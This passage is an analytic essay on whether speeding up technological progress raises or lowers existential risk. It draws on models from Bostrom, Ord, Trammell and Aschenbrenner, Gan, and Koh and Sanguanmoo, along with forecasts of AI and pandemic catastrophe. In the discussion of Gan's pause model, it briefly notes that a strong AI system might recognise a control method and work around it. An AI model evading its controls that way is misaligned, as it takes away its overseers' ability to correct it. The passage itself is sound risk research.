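A civilisation that could reach safety might still choose not to try if the way there were dangerous enough. Suppose getting past the peak carried a cumulative risk of 3, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of survival, while stopping at today's hazard rate would give civilisation another 1,000 years on average. Going on would be worth it only if the safe future beyond the peak were worth more than 20,000 years of life as it is now. Many longtermists would say it is, but someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries would stop.

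The same kind of sum can help someone who isn't sure whether we live in a time of perils. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that safety lies ahead and an 80 per cent chance that the danger will keep rising in proportion to consumption. If safety lies ahead, doubling the speed of progress would raise the chance of reaching it from 82 to 90 per cent, as in the first example. If the danger keeps rising, it would cut civilisation's expected lifespan from 130 years to 80. Weighted by those probabilities, going faster adds about 1.7 percentage points to the chance of a long future and takes 40 years off civilisation's expected lifespan. It is worth doing only if that long future would be worth more than about 2,300 years of civilisation.

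Speeding up progress in the hope of shortening the dangerous period is a bet that people who count millions of years of possible future lives would readily take, even though they think it will probably fail. It is a bad bet for people who care mostly about their own lives and their grandchildren's, unless faster progress also brings medicine that lets them live to see how it turns out.

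## Dangers that come with each new discovery

Getting through a dangerous period faster makes civilisation safer if the risk adds up year by year. But some dangers come from making discoveries, and a faster civilisation makes the same discoveries in fewer years. Speed may then leave the chance of survival unchanged, or even lower it.

### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that greatly improves people's lives, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball for humanity as a whole, but Bostrom suggests that the inventions that carried Europeans across the oceans were something like one for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. He expects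 that someone will eventually draw a black ball if the urn contains one and research continues.

"By default" means in a world like ours, where no authority can reliably stop every state or small group from using a dangerous invention. Bostrom thinks making such a world safe would take far stronger policing and global governance. The critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* notes that his definition of disaster also includes events well short of extinction, namely anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or the loss of more than half of global GDP. Humanity could recover from many disasters of that size, so a black ball is not always an existential catastrophe.

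If each ball has a probability p of being black, the chance of surviving n draws is (1 − p)^n, regardless of how fast the balls are drawn. With p at 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving 100 draws is about 90 per cent, whether they take a century or a decade.

Faster progress exposes people alive now to more of the danger from new discoveries, though it doesn't change humanity's chance of surviving any given number of them. Suppose humanity makes one important discovery a year, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone with 40 years left faces 40 discoveries and a 3.9 per cent chance of catastrophe. At double speed, they face 80 discoveries and a 7.7 per cent chance. They could still have a selfish reason to speed up, because they would also get twice as many beneficial discoveries, one of which might be a cure for ageing.

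Jones had already published a similar model in 2016, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe as "Russian roulette". In it, a given proportional rise in technology carries the same risk however long it takes. If every doubling carries a 1 per cent risk, three doublings carry a risk of about 3 per cent, whether they take about 105 years at 2 per cent annual growth or about half as long at 4 per cent.

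In Jones's model, if γ is above 1, people should stop advancing technology at some finite level, because each doubling of income adds less to their lives than the one before. His later figures can illustrate this. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, γ is 2 and incomes would otherwise stay the same, the first doubling justifies a risk of up to 7.7 per cent, the second 3.7 per cent, the third 1.8 per cent and the fourth 0.9 per cent. If each doubling carries a 1 per cent risk, people should therefore take three and then stop.

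Using a more general model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this advice to stop for good is best only under one exact combination of assumptions. The advice also ignores any danger from the technology people already have when they stop, and any discoveries that would lengthen their lives as well as raise their incomes.

### Bringing the end forward

If making discoveries is like drawing balls from an urn that contains a catastrophic one, faster progress brings the catastrophe sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord shows how much this matters to the usual case for progress. He imagines advancing all progress by a year, so that people achieve in 2099 everything they would have achieved in 2100, and asks whether humanity's end would also come a year earlier.

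Suppose an asteroid will wipe out humanity on a date we can't change. Bringing progress forward by one year then replaces a year at today's standard of living with a year at the standard people will have reached by the end. If life by then is ten times as good, the gain is worth nine years of life as it is now.

An invention could wipe us out soon after somebody discovers it. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the example of something like nuclear weapons, but easier to get and even more destructive. In that case, advancing progress by a year still skips a year at today's standard of living, but it also brings the end a year sooner, so humanity loses that year and gets nothing in return.

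Ord concludes that we know too little about how humanity will end to be confident that advancing progress is good. Evidence that progress has improved people's lives so far doesn't settle this, because their lives would have improved in the same way however humanity eventually ends.

This is a strong objection to assuming that faster progress is good for humanity in the long run, but it is weaker on the person-affecting view. Someone who will die of old age around 2065 is in much the same position as humanity waiting for the asteroid, because faster progress improves their remaining years without bringing their death closer. They lose out only if the fatal invention would arrive within their lifetime.

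Ord's two cases also leave out the possibility that hurrying prevents the end altogether, as it can when a civilisation escapes from state risk.

### When the pace itself is dangerous

So far each discovery has carried the same risk at any speed. Haste could also make discoveries more dangerous, or less. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress to their formula for the hazard rate:

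δ = k × A^α × s^ζ × x^β

As before, A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people consume, and k sets the overall level of danger. The new term, s, is the amount by which technology advances in a year. If ζ is 0, this speed has no direct effect on the hazard rate. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate, and if ζ is 2, it quadruples it.

Doubling the speed also halves the time civilisation spends at each level. With policy held fixed, the total risk of getting from one level of technology to another is therefore proportional to s^ζ divided by s, or s^(ζ − 1). Faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect on it if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

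The table shows the chance of surviving a stretch of progress that carries a cumulative risk of 0.2 at the present speed.

| ζ | Half speed | Present speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 82% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 67% |

A value below 1 would fit dangers that several projects share. A laboratory that stores deadly viruses could have a leak on any day, whether it is running one project or five. Running five at once is therefore less risky than running them one after another, because the laboratory can close sooner.

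If five teams each create a new virus that has its own 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is the same whether the teams do this in the same year or in different decades, as with the urn when ζ = 1.

A value of ζ above 1 would fit inventions that overwhelm the people checking them, or that make each other more dangerous. Ten inspectors may be able to check ten new products a year carefully, but not a hundred. If the danger comes from combining two new technologies that nobody has tried together, releasing twice as many at once creates about four times as many pairs, so ζ is about 2. Faster progress also leaves less time to learn from one accident before the next invention arrives.

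Nobody has measured ζ, and it probably differs from one technology to another. A value above 1 seems more likely to me for anything that people are supposed to test before release, because people in a hurry usually skimp on testing first.

If discoveries are the only source of danger, stopping completely is the safest choice whenever ζ is above 0, because people then never make the later, risky discoveries. But a civilisation that only slows down still makes every discovery in the end, and if ζ is 0.5, halving its speed raises the total risk by 41 per cent.

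In reality civilisation faces both kinds of danger. Suppose state risk is 0.05 per cent a year at any speed, step risk is 0.2 per cent a year at the present speed, and ζ is 2. Civilisation has a stretch ahead of it that would take 100 years at the present speed. These are the totals:

| Speed | Years taken | Yearly hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 50 | 0.85% | 65% |
| Present | 100 | 0.25% | 78% |
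| Half | 200 | 0.10% | 82% |
| A quarter | 400 | 0.0625% | 78% |

In this example, the safest speed is half the present one. Slowing to a quarter would be no safer than staying at the present speed, because the state risk would have four times as long to build up. When ζ is 2, the safest speed as a multiple of the present one is the square root of state risk divided by step risk. If step risk were 100 times as large as state risk, the safest speed would be a tenth of today's. The safest speed is never zero while there is any state risk.

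### How policy changes the result

Those totals assume that people take the same precautions at any speed. The ideal planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model takes more precautions when progress speeds up, because the danger is greater. Once the planner has started giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below

1 + β/(γ − 1)

When β is 2, the limit is 5 if γ is 1.5 and 3 if γ is 2. Faster progress can therefore make civilisation safer even when haste makes each discovery much more dangerous.

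Suppose ζ and β are both 2 and γ is 1.5. With no change in policy, doubling the speed would quadruple the yearly hazard but halve the time civilisation spends at each level, so the total risk would double. The planner responds by cutting consumption by about 43 per cent, so the yearly hazard rises by only about 32 per cent and the total risk falls by about a third.

It is hard to imagine a government responding to a burst of invention by nearly halving what its citizens consume. The higher limit also applies only after the planner has begun to make sacrifices. Until then the limit is still 1, and in the simulation of state risk the planner makes no sacrifices until about 2049. If that simulation is roughly right, policy will offer no such protection for the next two decades.

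The result depends on one precaution being able to cover many experiments at once. Suppose people can halve a risk by halving their consumption for a year. If they run two experiments in different years, they have to make that sacrifice twice, but if they run both in the same year, they make it once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this assumption is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can catch outbreaks early from any laboratory in the area. It doesn't hold for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. They accept that their formula exaggerates the benefit, and that in other plausible models policy would probably not make faster progress safer.

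### When nobody can hurry the safety measures

Precautions can also fall behind technology because they take a certain number of years, however much people spend on them. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, civilisation has an 82 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely if technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, but no chance if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5.

The turning point lies between those two paths. If technology grows as (1 + t)^n, with t in centuries, the hazard rate per century is 0.1 × (1 + t)^(n − 2). Cumulative risk is then 0.1/(1 − n) if n is below 1, and infinite otherwise. Even below that limit, faster growth greatly reduces the chance of survival, from 90 per cent when technology stands still (n = 0) to 37 per cent when n is 0.9.

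The danger would be hard to notice at first. After a century, the chance of having survived is 92 per cent on the fast path and 94 per cent on the slow one. After 1,000 years the figures are 63 and 87 per cent, and after 10,000 years they are 16 and 84.

Technology usually grows by a percentage each year, and if that growth is steady, it would eventually outpace the policies in this example, however slow it is. A fairer comparison would let safety improve by a percentage too. Suppose technology raises the hazard rate by 2 per cent a year and safety measures lower it by 3 per cent. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative risk over all future time is 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, and the chance of survival is about 90 per cent. If faster technological progress raises the hazard rate by 2.5 per cent a year instead, the chance of survival falls to 82 per cent. At 3 per cent, the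 hazard rate no longer falls, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

So the speed of technological progress matters less than the gap between it and the speed of progress in safety. If both speeds doubled in the last example, civilisation would be safer, because the danger would fade twice as fast.

### When safety depends on research

Safety measures can depend on research rather than on the date, and a delay is then useful if the research gets results. Gan models an AI company that doesn't know how productive its safety research will be and risks a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

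The monthly hazard rate in the model is

(h + b × s) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running the company's current system, b × s is the danger of advancing to a stronger one at speed s, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both dangers. The danger of advancing is proportional to speed, so ζ is 1.

If the company pauses and later resumes the same path at the same speed, a short pause lowers total risk when

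m × H > w

where H is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is roughly the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w is the hazard of running the current system for that month. This is the same trade-off as in Bostrom's and Binder's models, with a month of research on one side and a month of exposure on the other.

At the start of the 18 months, the remaining cumulative hazard (H) is about 1.39. A month's pause for research removes a fraction m = 0.086 of it. That reduces the hazard by about 0.12, some 50 times the 0.002 that the wait adds (w). By month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the current system is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. If research achieves nothing, m is 0 and a pause only adds danger.

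Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the advanced system exists, which favours pausing late. Gan tests this by modelling a year-long pause in which the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. In this model, pausing at all matters much more than choosing the best month to start. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what people learn at the start is useless by then, the best time to begin the pause is after about nine months, which gives a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the start. If only one of those conditions holds, the best time is at or near the start.

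### How a 75 per cent risk becomes 8 per cent

In Gan's most striking result, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed and 8 per cent under a plan called "learn-then-replay", which gives customers nothing for 30 months. The company spends all its computing power on safety research for the first 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, the original path by then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

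The 75 per cent figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan's figure for it also rests on a judgement. The AI Futures Project thought that a particular set of regulations would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treats those regulations as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce that result, a month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger.

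The two headline figures assume different levels of research productivity. The 75 per cent risk at full speed uses the full estimate, while the 8 per cent risk under the plan assumes that research is only 69 per cent as productive. Under Gan's equations, the plan would cut the risk from 75 to 2 per cent if both figures used the full estimate, and from about 88 to 8 per cent if both used the lower one. Comparing 75 with 8 per cent therefore slightly understates the plan's benefit within the model.

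The other assumptions, which favour the plan, are that lessons from early systems protect people equally well from much stronger ones, that the company obeys the rules, and that the danger ends once the most advanced system is complete. The first of these is the most doubtful, because a method that controls a weak system might fail on one that can recognise the method and work around it.

Gan mainly examines what a government could promise. The scenario limits the hazard to about 5 per cent a month and the delay to 12 months, because a rival might catch up after that. Without safety research, the final system's hazard would be 57 times the monthly limit. Getting below the limit requires halving the hazard nearly six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were half as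 productive, it would take about 34 months, and no policy could meet both limits.

If safety research achieved nothing, slowing development by permanently limiting its computing power would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, because the company would spend longer running each dangerous system. A year's pause at the start would still lower the risk by about 5 points, because the company's computing power would keep growing during the pause and it would later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. This benefit assumes that ζ is 1, which means that rushing doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If it did, catching up after a pause could add risk.

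### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

In Gan's model, people know how dangerous each system is but not how well research will work. In reality, people often don't know whether a technology is dangerous at all, and the speed of progress affects how they find out. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, where people find out more by using a technology more widely, from learning by waiting, where they find out more as time passes. If a million people take a new drug, doctors will soon discover a rare allergic reaction. But if the drug causes cancer after 20 years, giving it to more people won't reveal that any sooner.

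Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can reverse a technology's expansion, so learning by doing can leave society stuck with something harmful. Learning by waiting, though, delays the benefits if the technology turns out to be good.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad. Over the next 20 years, at full scale, society would gain 10 a year if it is good and lose 8 a year if it is bad. Releasing it at once has an expected value of 20. If waiting a year would reveal which it is, the expected value rises to 95, because society gets 19 good years half the time and loses nothing otherwise. If people can learn only by using it, waiting achieves nothing, but a year's trial at a tenth of full scale has an expected value of about 87. This is less than 95 because society is stuck with a tenth of the full harm if the technology is bad.

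A company that kept all the gains and paid for almost none of the harm might choose differently, because it would expect about 100 from releasing the technology at once and 95 from waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo study how a government should regulate such a company when it doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants.

One recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can expand at each date. The government raises the cap after good news and holds it steady after bad news. Below the cap, the company pays no tax or penalty. To set the cap, the government works out what it would do if it ran the technology itself with only its own information.

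Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy offers a better worst-case guarantee than a speed limit. Under the limit, the company can't go faster than the government would choose. If it goes more slowly, society does at least as well, because a company that is keener on risk than everyone else would hold back only if it had good reason to. If the number of possible technology levels is limited, the speed limit is also the only policy offering this guarantee that the government would never have reason to abandon later.

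The worst case here covers what the company might know or want, but not a government that misjudges the technology. If officials think a dangerous system is probably safe, they will set the limit too high, and the proof doesn't protect against that. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limit and how anyone would enforce it.

In an extension of the model, waiting provides information and also gives a bad technology time to become good, for example because safety researchers fix it. This happens more slowly the further the technology has spread. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, but the government has an extra reason to set it low early on.

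Koh and Sanguanmoo think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. That is a fair argument for learning by doing, but we would expect the early steps to be harmless even if a later one were catastrophic.

Learning by doing is hardest with a technology that could cause extinction, because people can learn from using it only at scales where they would survive a failure. If the danger appears only above some larger scale, every smaller trial will go well, and a limit on the speed of progress that adapts to trial results will keep rising until it allows the catastrophe.

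## What the historical record and forecasts show

Experiments can't measure the risk of human extinction, so the numbers in these models have to come from other evidence. Death rates and the past benefits of medicine are fairly well recorded, but the only evidence on the dangers of new technology comes from near misses, short track records and forecasters' opinions.

### How far mortality has fallen

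In 1800, global life expectancy at birth was probably about 30 years, and roughly four in ten children died before they were five. Life expectancy had risen to 56.1 years by 1970 and 72.8 by 2019, according to data in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024). The United Nations reports that it fell to 70.9 during the Covid-19 pandemic and was 73.3 in 2024. The highest life expectancy of any country has risen by about two and a half years per decade since 1840 (*Changes in life expectancy 1950–2010*).

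Each year of progress has added about three months to life expectancy in the leading country. Adults gained less than this, because much of the early improvement came from saving babies.

Historians and economists still argue about why people began living longer. According to Lutz and Kebede's *Education and Health* (2018), Thomas McKeown credited better living standards for the fall in British mortality between 1850 and the early 1900s, and thought medical discoveries had contributed little. Samuel Preston later found that people in the twentieth century lived longer than earlier people with the same income, which he attributed to medical progress and health care. Lutz and Kebede argue that education deserves much of the credit usually given to income.

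Most analysts agree that science and technology underpinned the change in the twentieth century, according to *Why has under-5 mortality decreased at such different rates in different countries?*. Clancy cites research that attributes 68 to 80 per cent of the fall in young children's deaths to "technical progress", meaning whatever income, women's education and the number of doctors don't explain. He estimates that science accounts for about 56 per cent of recent gains in life expectancy, including a little for the wealth it creates. The split is partly arbitrary, because his calculation counts clean water as a benefit of wealth even though cities needed the germ theory of disease to know why it mattered.

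### Why the gains have slowed

Gains in life expectancy slowed sharply in many rich countries around 2012, well before Covid-19 (*Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities*). This was partly because deaths from heart disease and strokes began falling more slowly. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) forecasts slower gains for people born between 1939 and 2000 in high-income countries. It traces more than half of the slowdown to death rates under the age of five, which are already so low that they can't fall much further.

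Future gains in life expectancy will therefore have to come mainly from keeping older people alive, which may be possible. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* points out that many experts also thought progress was nearly exhausted in the 1960s, just before deaths from heart disease fell sharply. Life expectancy is still rising in the leading regions of Spain, Italy and Switzerland.

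US life expectancy reached a record 79.0 years in 2024, and *US life expectancy on track to reach record high* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the death rate fell again in 2025, partly because fewer people died of drug overdoses. Life expectancy in Switzerland is 84.3 years. Salon's *Rising US life expectancy isn't what it seems* (2026) cites a study finding that 46 per cent of American deaths before 65 would not have happened at the death rates of similar countries. Americans could therefore gain about five years without new inventions. This weakens the case for taking risks to lengthen lives, although catching up with Switzerland would not help someone who hopes to live to 200.

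### Near misses and new dangers

Nuclear weapons have the longest record of any technology that might end civilisation, and it includes some alarming moments:

- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
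- In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into American warning computers and looked like a huge Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing.
- In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that the alarm was false.
- In January 1995, Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides opened his nuclear briefcase.

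To turn these incidents into a hazard rate, we would have to know how close each came to war. If each had a 1 per cent chance of starting one, the rate from all four is about 0.05 per cent a year over 80 years. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the rate is 0.5 per cent a year, and the world would still have had a two in three chance of getting through all four. An optimist can also say that people caught the errors each time, as they were supposed to. Even a full nuclear war might leave enough survivors to rebuild.

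Surviving this long is weak evidence that the danger is small. If the chance of a civilisation-ending war were 0.1 per cent a year, we would have had a 92 per cent chance of lasting 80 years. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been 45 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be about two-thirds confident in the lower one. For a technology that has existed for five years, that confidence would rise only from 50 per cent to 51. The bound on natural extinction is much tighter because it is based on hundreds of thousands of years of human survival.

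Survivorship bias weakens this evidence further.

The record is even less useful for engineered pathogens. Clancy cites a 2014 book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the difficulty of the laboratory work has held back biological weapons more than a lack of materials has. AI could make that work easier, in which case past safety is a poor guide to future risk. Growiec and Prettner find no historical precedent or close analogy for estimating the risk from AI itself.

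### What a year without science would cost

Clancy, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tries to weigh the benefits of science against the danger of engineered viruses. He imagines pausing all scientific research for a year. He assumes that science will soon allow small groups to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature, and that everyone will then face an extra chance of death, d, every year. The pause would delay this period by a year. He leaves out dangers from AI because companies, rather than academic scientists, now drive its progress.

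The danger would arrive long before most of the benefits. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to become useful technology in rich countries and another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. An engineered virus could spread everywhere in weeks, so he starts the dangerous period after 15 years.

He explains the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the dangerous period begins. A year of science means an extra year of danger, with a probability d of killing the child. The grandchild would then never exist either, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. In return, the grandchild gets two small benefits:

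- Income is 0.25 per cent higher. In Clancy's units a healthy year is worth 2 and this rise is worth 0.0025, so it improves the grandchild's life by about 0.125 per cent.
- Life is about 0.19 years longer, which is 56 per cent of the usual yearly gain in global life expectancy. That adds about 0.26 per cent.

The year of science is worth having if 2d is less than the sum of these benefits, which means d must be below about 0.19 per cent a year.

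Clancy's full models cover the whole world and later generations, and discount the future by 2 per cent a year in case the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply. The break-even level is 0.15 per cent a year if medical progress permanently raises population growth. It is 0.13 per cent in a more realistic version, where the number of births stays constant and lifespans level off near 120. For comparison, Covid-19 killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population in 2021.

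To estimate the actual danger, Clancy uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar counts 169 participants: 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. Clancy converts the tournament's forecasts about engineered pandemics into yearly risks, which requires many assumptions.

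| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly chance of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extra yearly chance of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the long-run future above which pausing is better | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

If we leave extinction aside, the benefits of science easily outweigh its dangers. Even the experts' figure for d is less than a third of the break-even level. In the realistic model, a dollar spent on science does 48 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year, compared with 69 times if there were no danger.

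Extinction changes the result because it would also destroy any future beyond the period Clancy can model. The last row of the table measures that future in years of the present world's total welfare. In the realistic model with the experts' figures, a year of science is worth only about eight days of that welfare, since most of its benefits come decades later and to people who are already fairly well off. It also brings a 0.023 per cent chance of losing the future. Eight days divided by 0.023 per cent is about 95 years, so anyone who values that future at more than 95 years of present welfare should prefer the pause.

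Clancy still favours faster science. He thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the superforecasters are right. If the experts are right instead, he sees an even chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, so that a pause would come too late. He sees a separate even chance that faster science would help people escape the danger. That leaves about a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

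He declines to multiply this out, but if there is a 6 per cent chance that the experts' estimate of extinction risk is right, pausing is better as long as the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. This ignores the possibility that faster science lowers the risk. A 6 per cent chance is therefore reassuring for someone who cares about the next few centuries, but not for a longtermist.

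### Experts and superforecasters

The median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Participants debated for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

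Clancy offers some evidence for trusting the superforecasters. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Those most worried about AI also gave a much higher chance (0.14 per cent against 0.01) of a disaster from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, which looks like general pessimism. In an earlier study, specialists' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, when there was apparently only one.

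Later results make this less convincing. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk.

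Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common. Half of the experts also dropped out.

People are also bad at estimating tiny probabilities. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but Clancy's two extinction figures differ by a factor of only about 140.

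### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who is asked and about what. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance of AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. When organisers put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event, the median was around 50 per cent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)), but people who attend a talk on AI risk are not typical. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. This could be because knowing less makes people complacent, or because worried people read more about safety.

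The median estimate of existential risk from artificial intelligence across 241 language models was 10 per cent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). These estimates probably reflect the human surveys in the models' training data, so their agreement is not much evidence.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10 per cent. But "catastrophic" here could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone.

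In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel it surveys regularly about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. The median estimates were 5 and 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

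Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the two groups gave almost identical forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. Superforecasters are now more worried than experts about smaller disasters, giving a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62 per cent. The gap on extinction may be harder to close. In an earlier project with 22 people from opposite camps, the worried group estimated the risk at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

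Converting these forecasts into yearly rates shows whether forecasters expect a time of perils. The pandemic rows are Clancy's calculations from the 2022 tournament, for an engineered disease that kills more than 1 per cent of people. The AI rows come from the same kind of calculation, using the 2026 panel's medians.

| Danger | Until 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
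| Engineered pandemic, experts | 0.18% | 0.41% | 0.13% |
| AI catastrophe with slow progress, experts | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| AI catastrophe with rapid progress, experts | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In every row, the danger is lower after 2050 than in the two decades before. This weakly supports the time of perils hypothesis, since the differences are small and people tend to round their answers. None of the rates falls close to zero by 2100, as it would have to for a civilisation to survive for very long.

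### Checking the models against the forecasts

The same panel also forecast AI's benefits, and expects them to be far smaller than those assumed in the models. Jones assumed that AI would bring 10 per cent economic growth, and Growiec and Prettner assumed 30 per cent. The median expert expects 5 per cent in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one in ten chance of at least 10 per cent. The panel expects Americans to live to 95 on average by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). It also expects life satisfaction to stay almost flat, which counts against assuming that life after a launch would be twice as good.

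A life expectancy of 95 is far below Bostrom's 1,400 years. But 95 is a median forecast, which can be consistent with a small chance of much longer lives, and in the go/no-go model even a 1 per cent chance of living 1,400 years justifies a 25 per cent risk. Bostrom's argument therefore still holds under these forecasts if people accept that kind of gamble, though the forecasts don't show that experts expect the outcome it relies on.

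Without that small chance, the decision is much closer. The panel's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rises from 2 to 10 per cent with rapid progress. If, pessimistically, the catastrophe came at once and killed everyone, the average person, with 40 years left, would have to gain at least three and a half years of life for the extra 8 points of risk to be worth taking. Most people alive now might gain that much from rapid progress, but many of the old would not. On the impersonal view, the gain is trivial if even a small part of those 8 points is a risk of extinction.

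That comparison may overstate the danger of faster progress, because the forecasts stop in 2100. A world with slow progress might build the same dangerous systems in 2120, in which case some of the 8 points would be risk that was only postponed. The forecasts don't show how much of the risk would be postponed and how much avoided, though the case for acceleration depends on this.

More information about today's AI may not settle the argument either. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on a popular podcast had said about AI. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk rarely disagreed about present facts. For instance, the researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could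 recover from its failures. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, which will show who is better at forecasting eight years ahead. None of these surveys measures how much a year of safety research reduces the danger, even though the best launch date in Bostrom's and Binder's models depends on it.

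## Changing the order of inventions, or pausing, in practice

So far, faster progress has mostly meant making the same inventions in less time. But a society could also speed up some inventions and delay others, or pause work on one technology while continuing the rest.

### Defences before weapons

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom called changing the order of inventions "differential technological development". He advised slowing down technologies that threaten human survival and speeding up those that protect against them or against natural disasters. In biology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostic tests, and he wanted to delay the development of new biological weapons for as long as possible.

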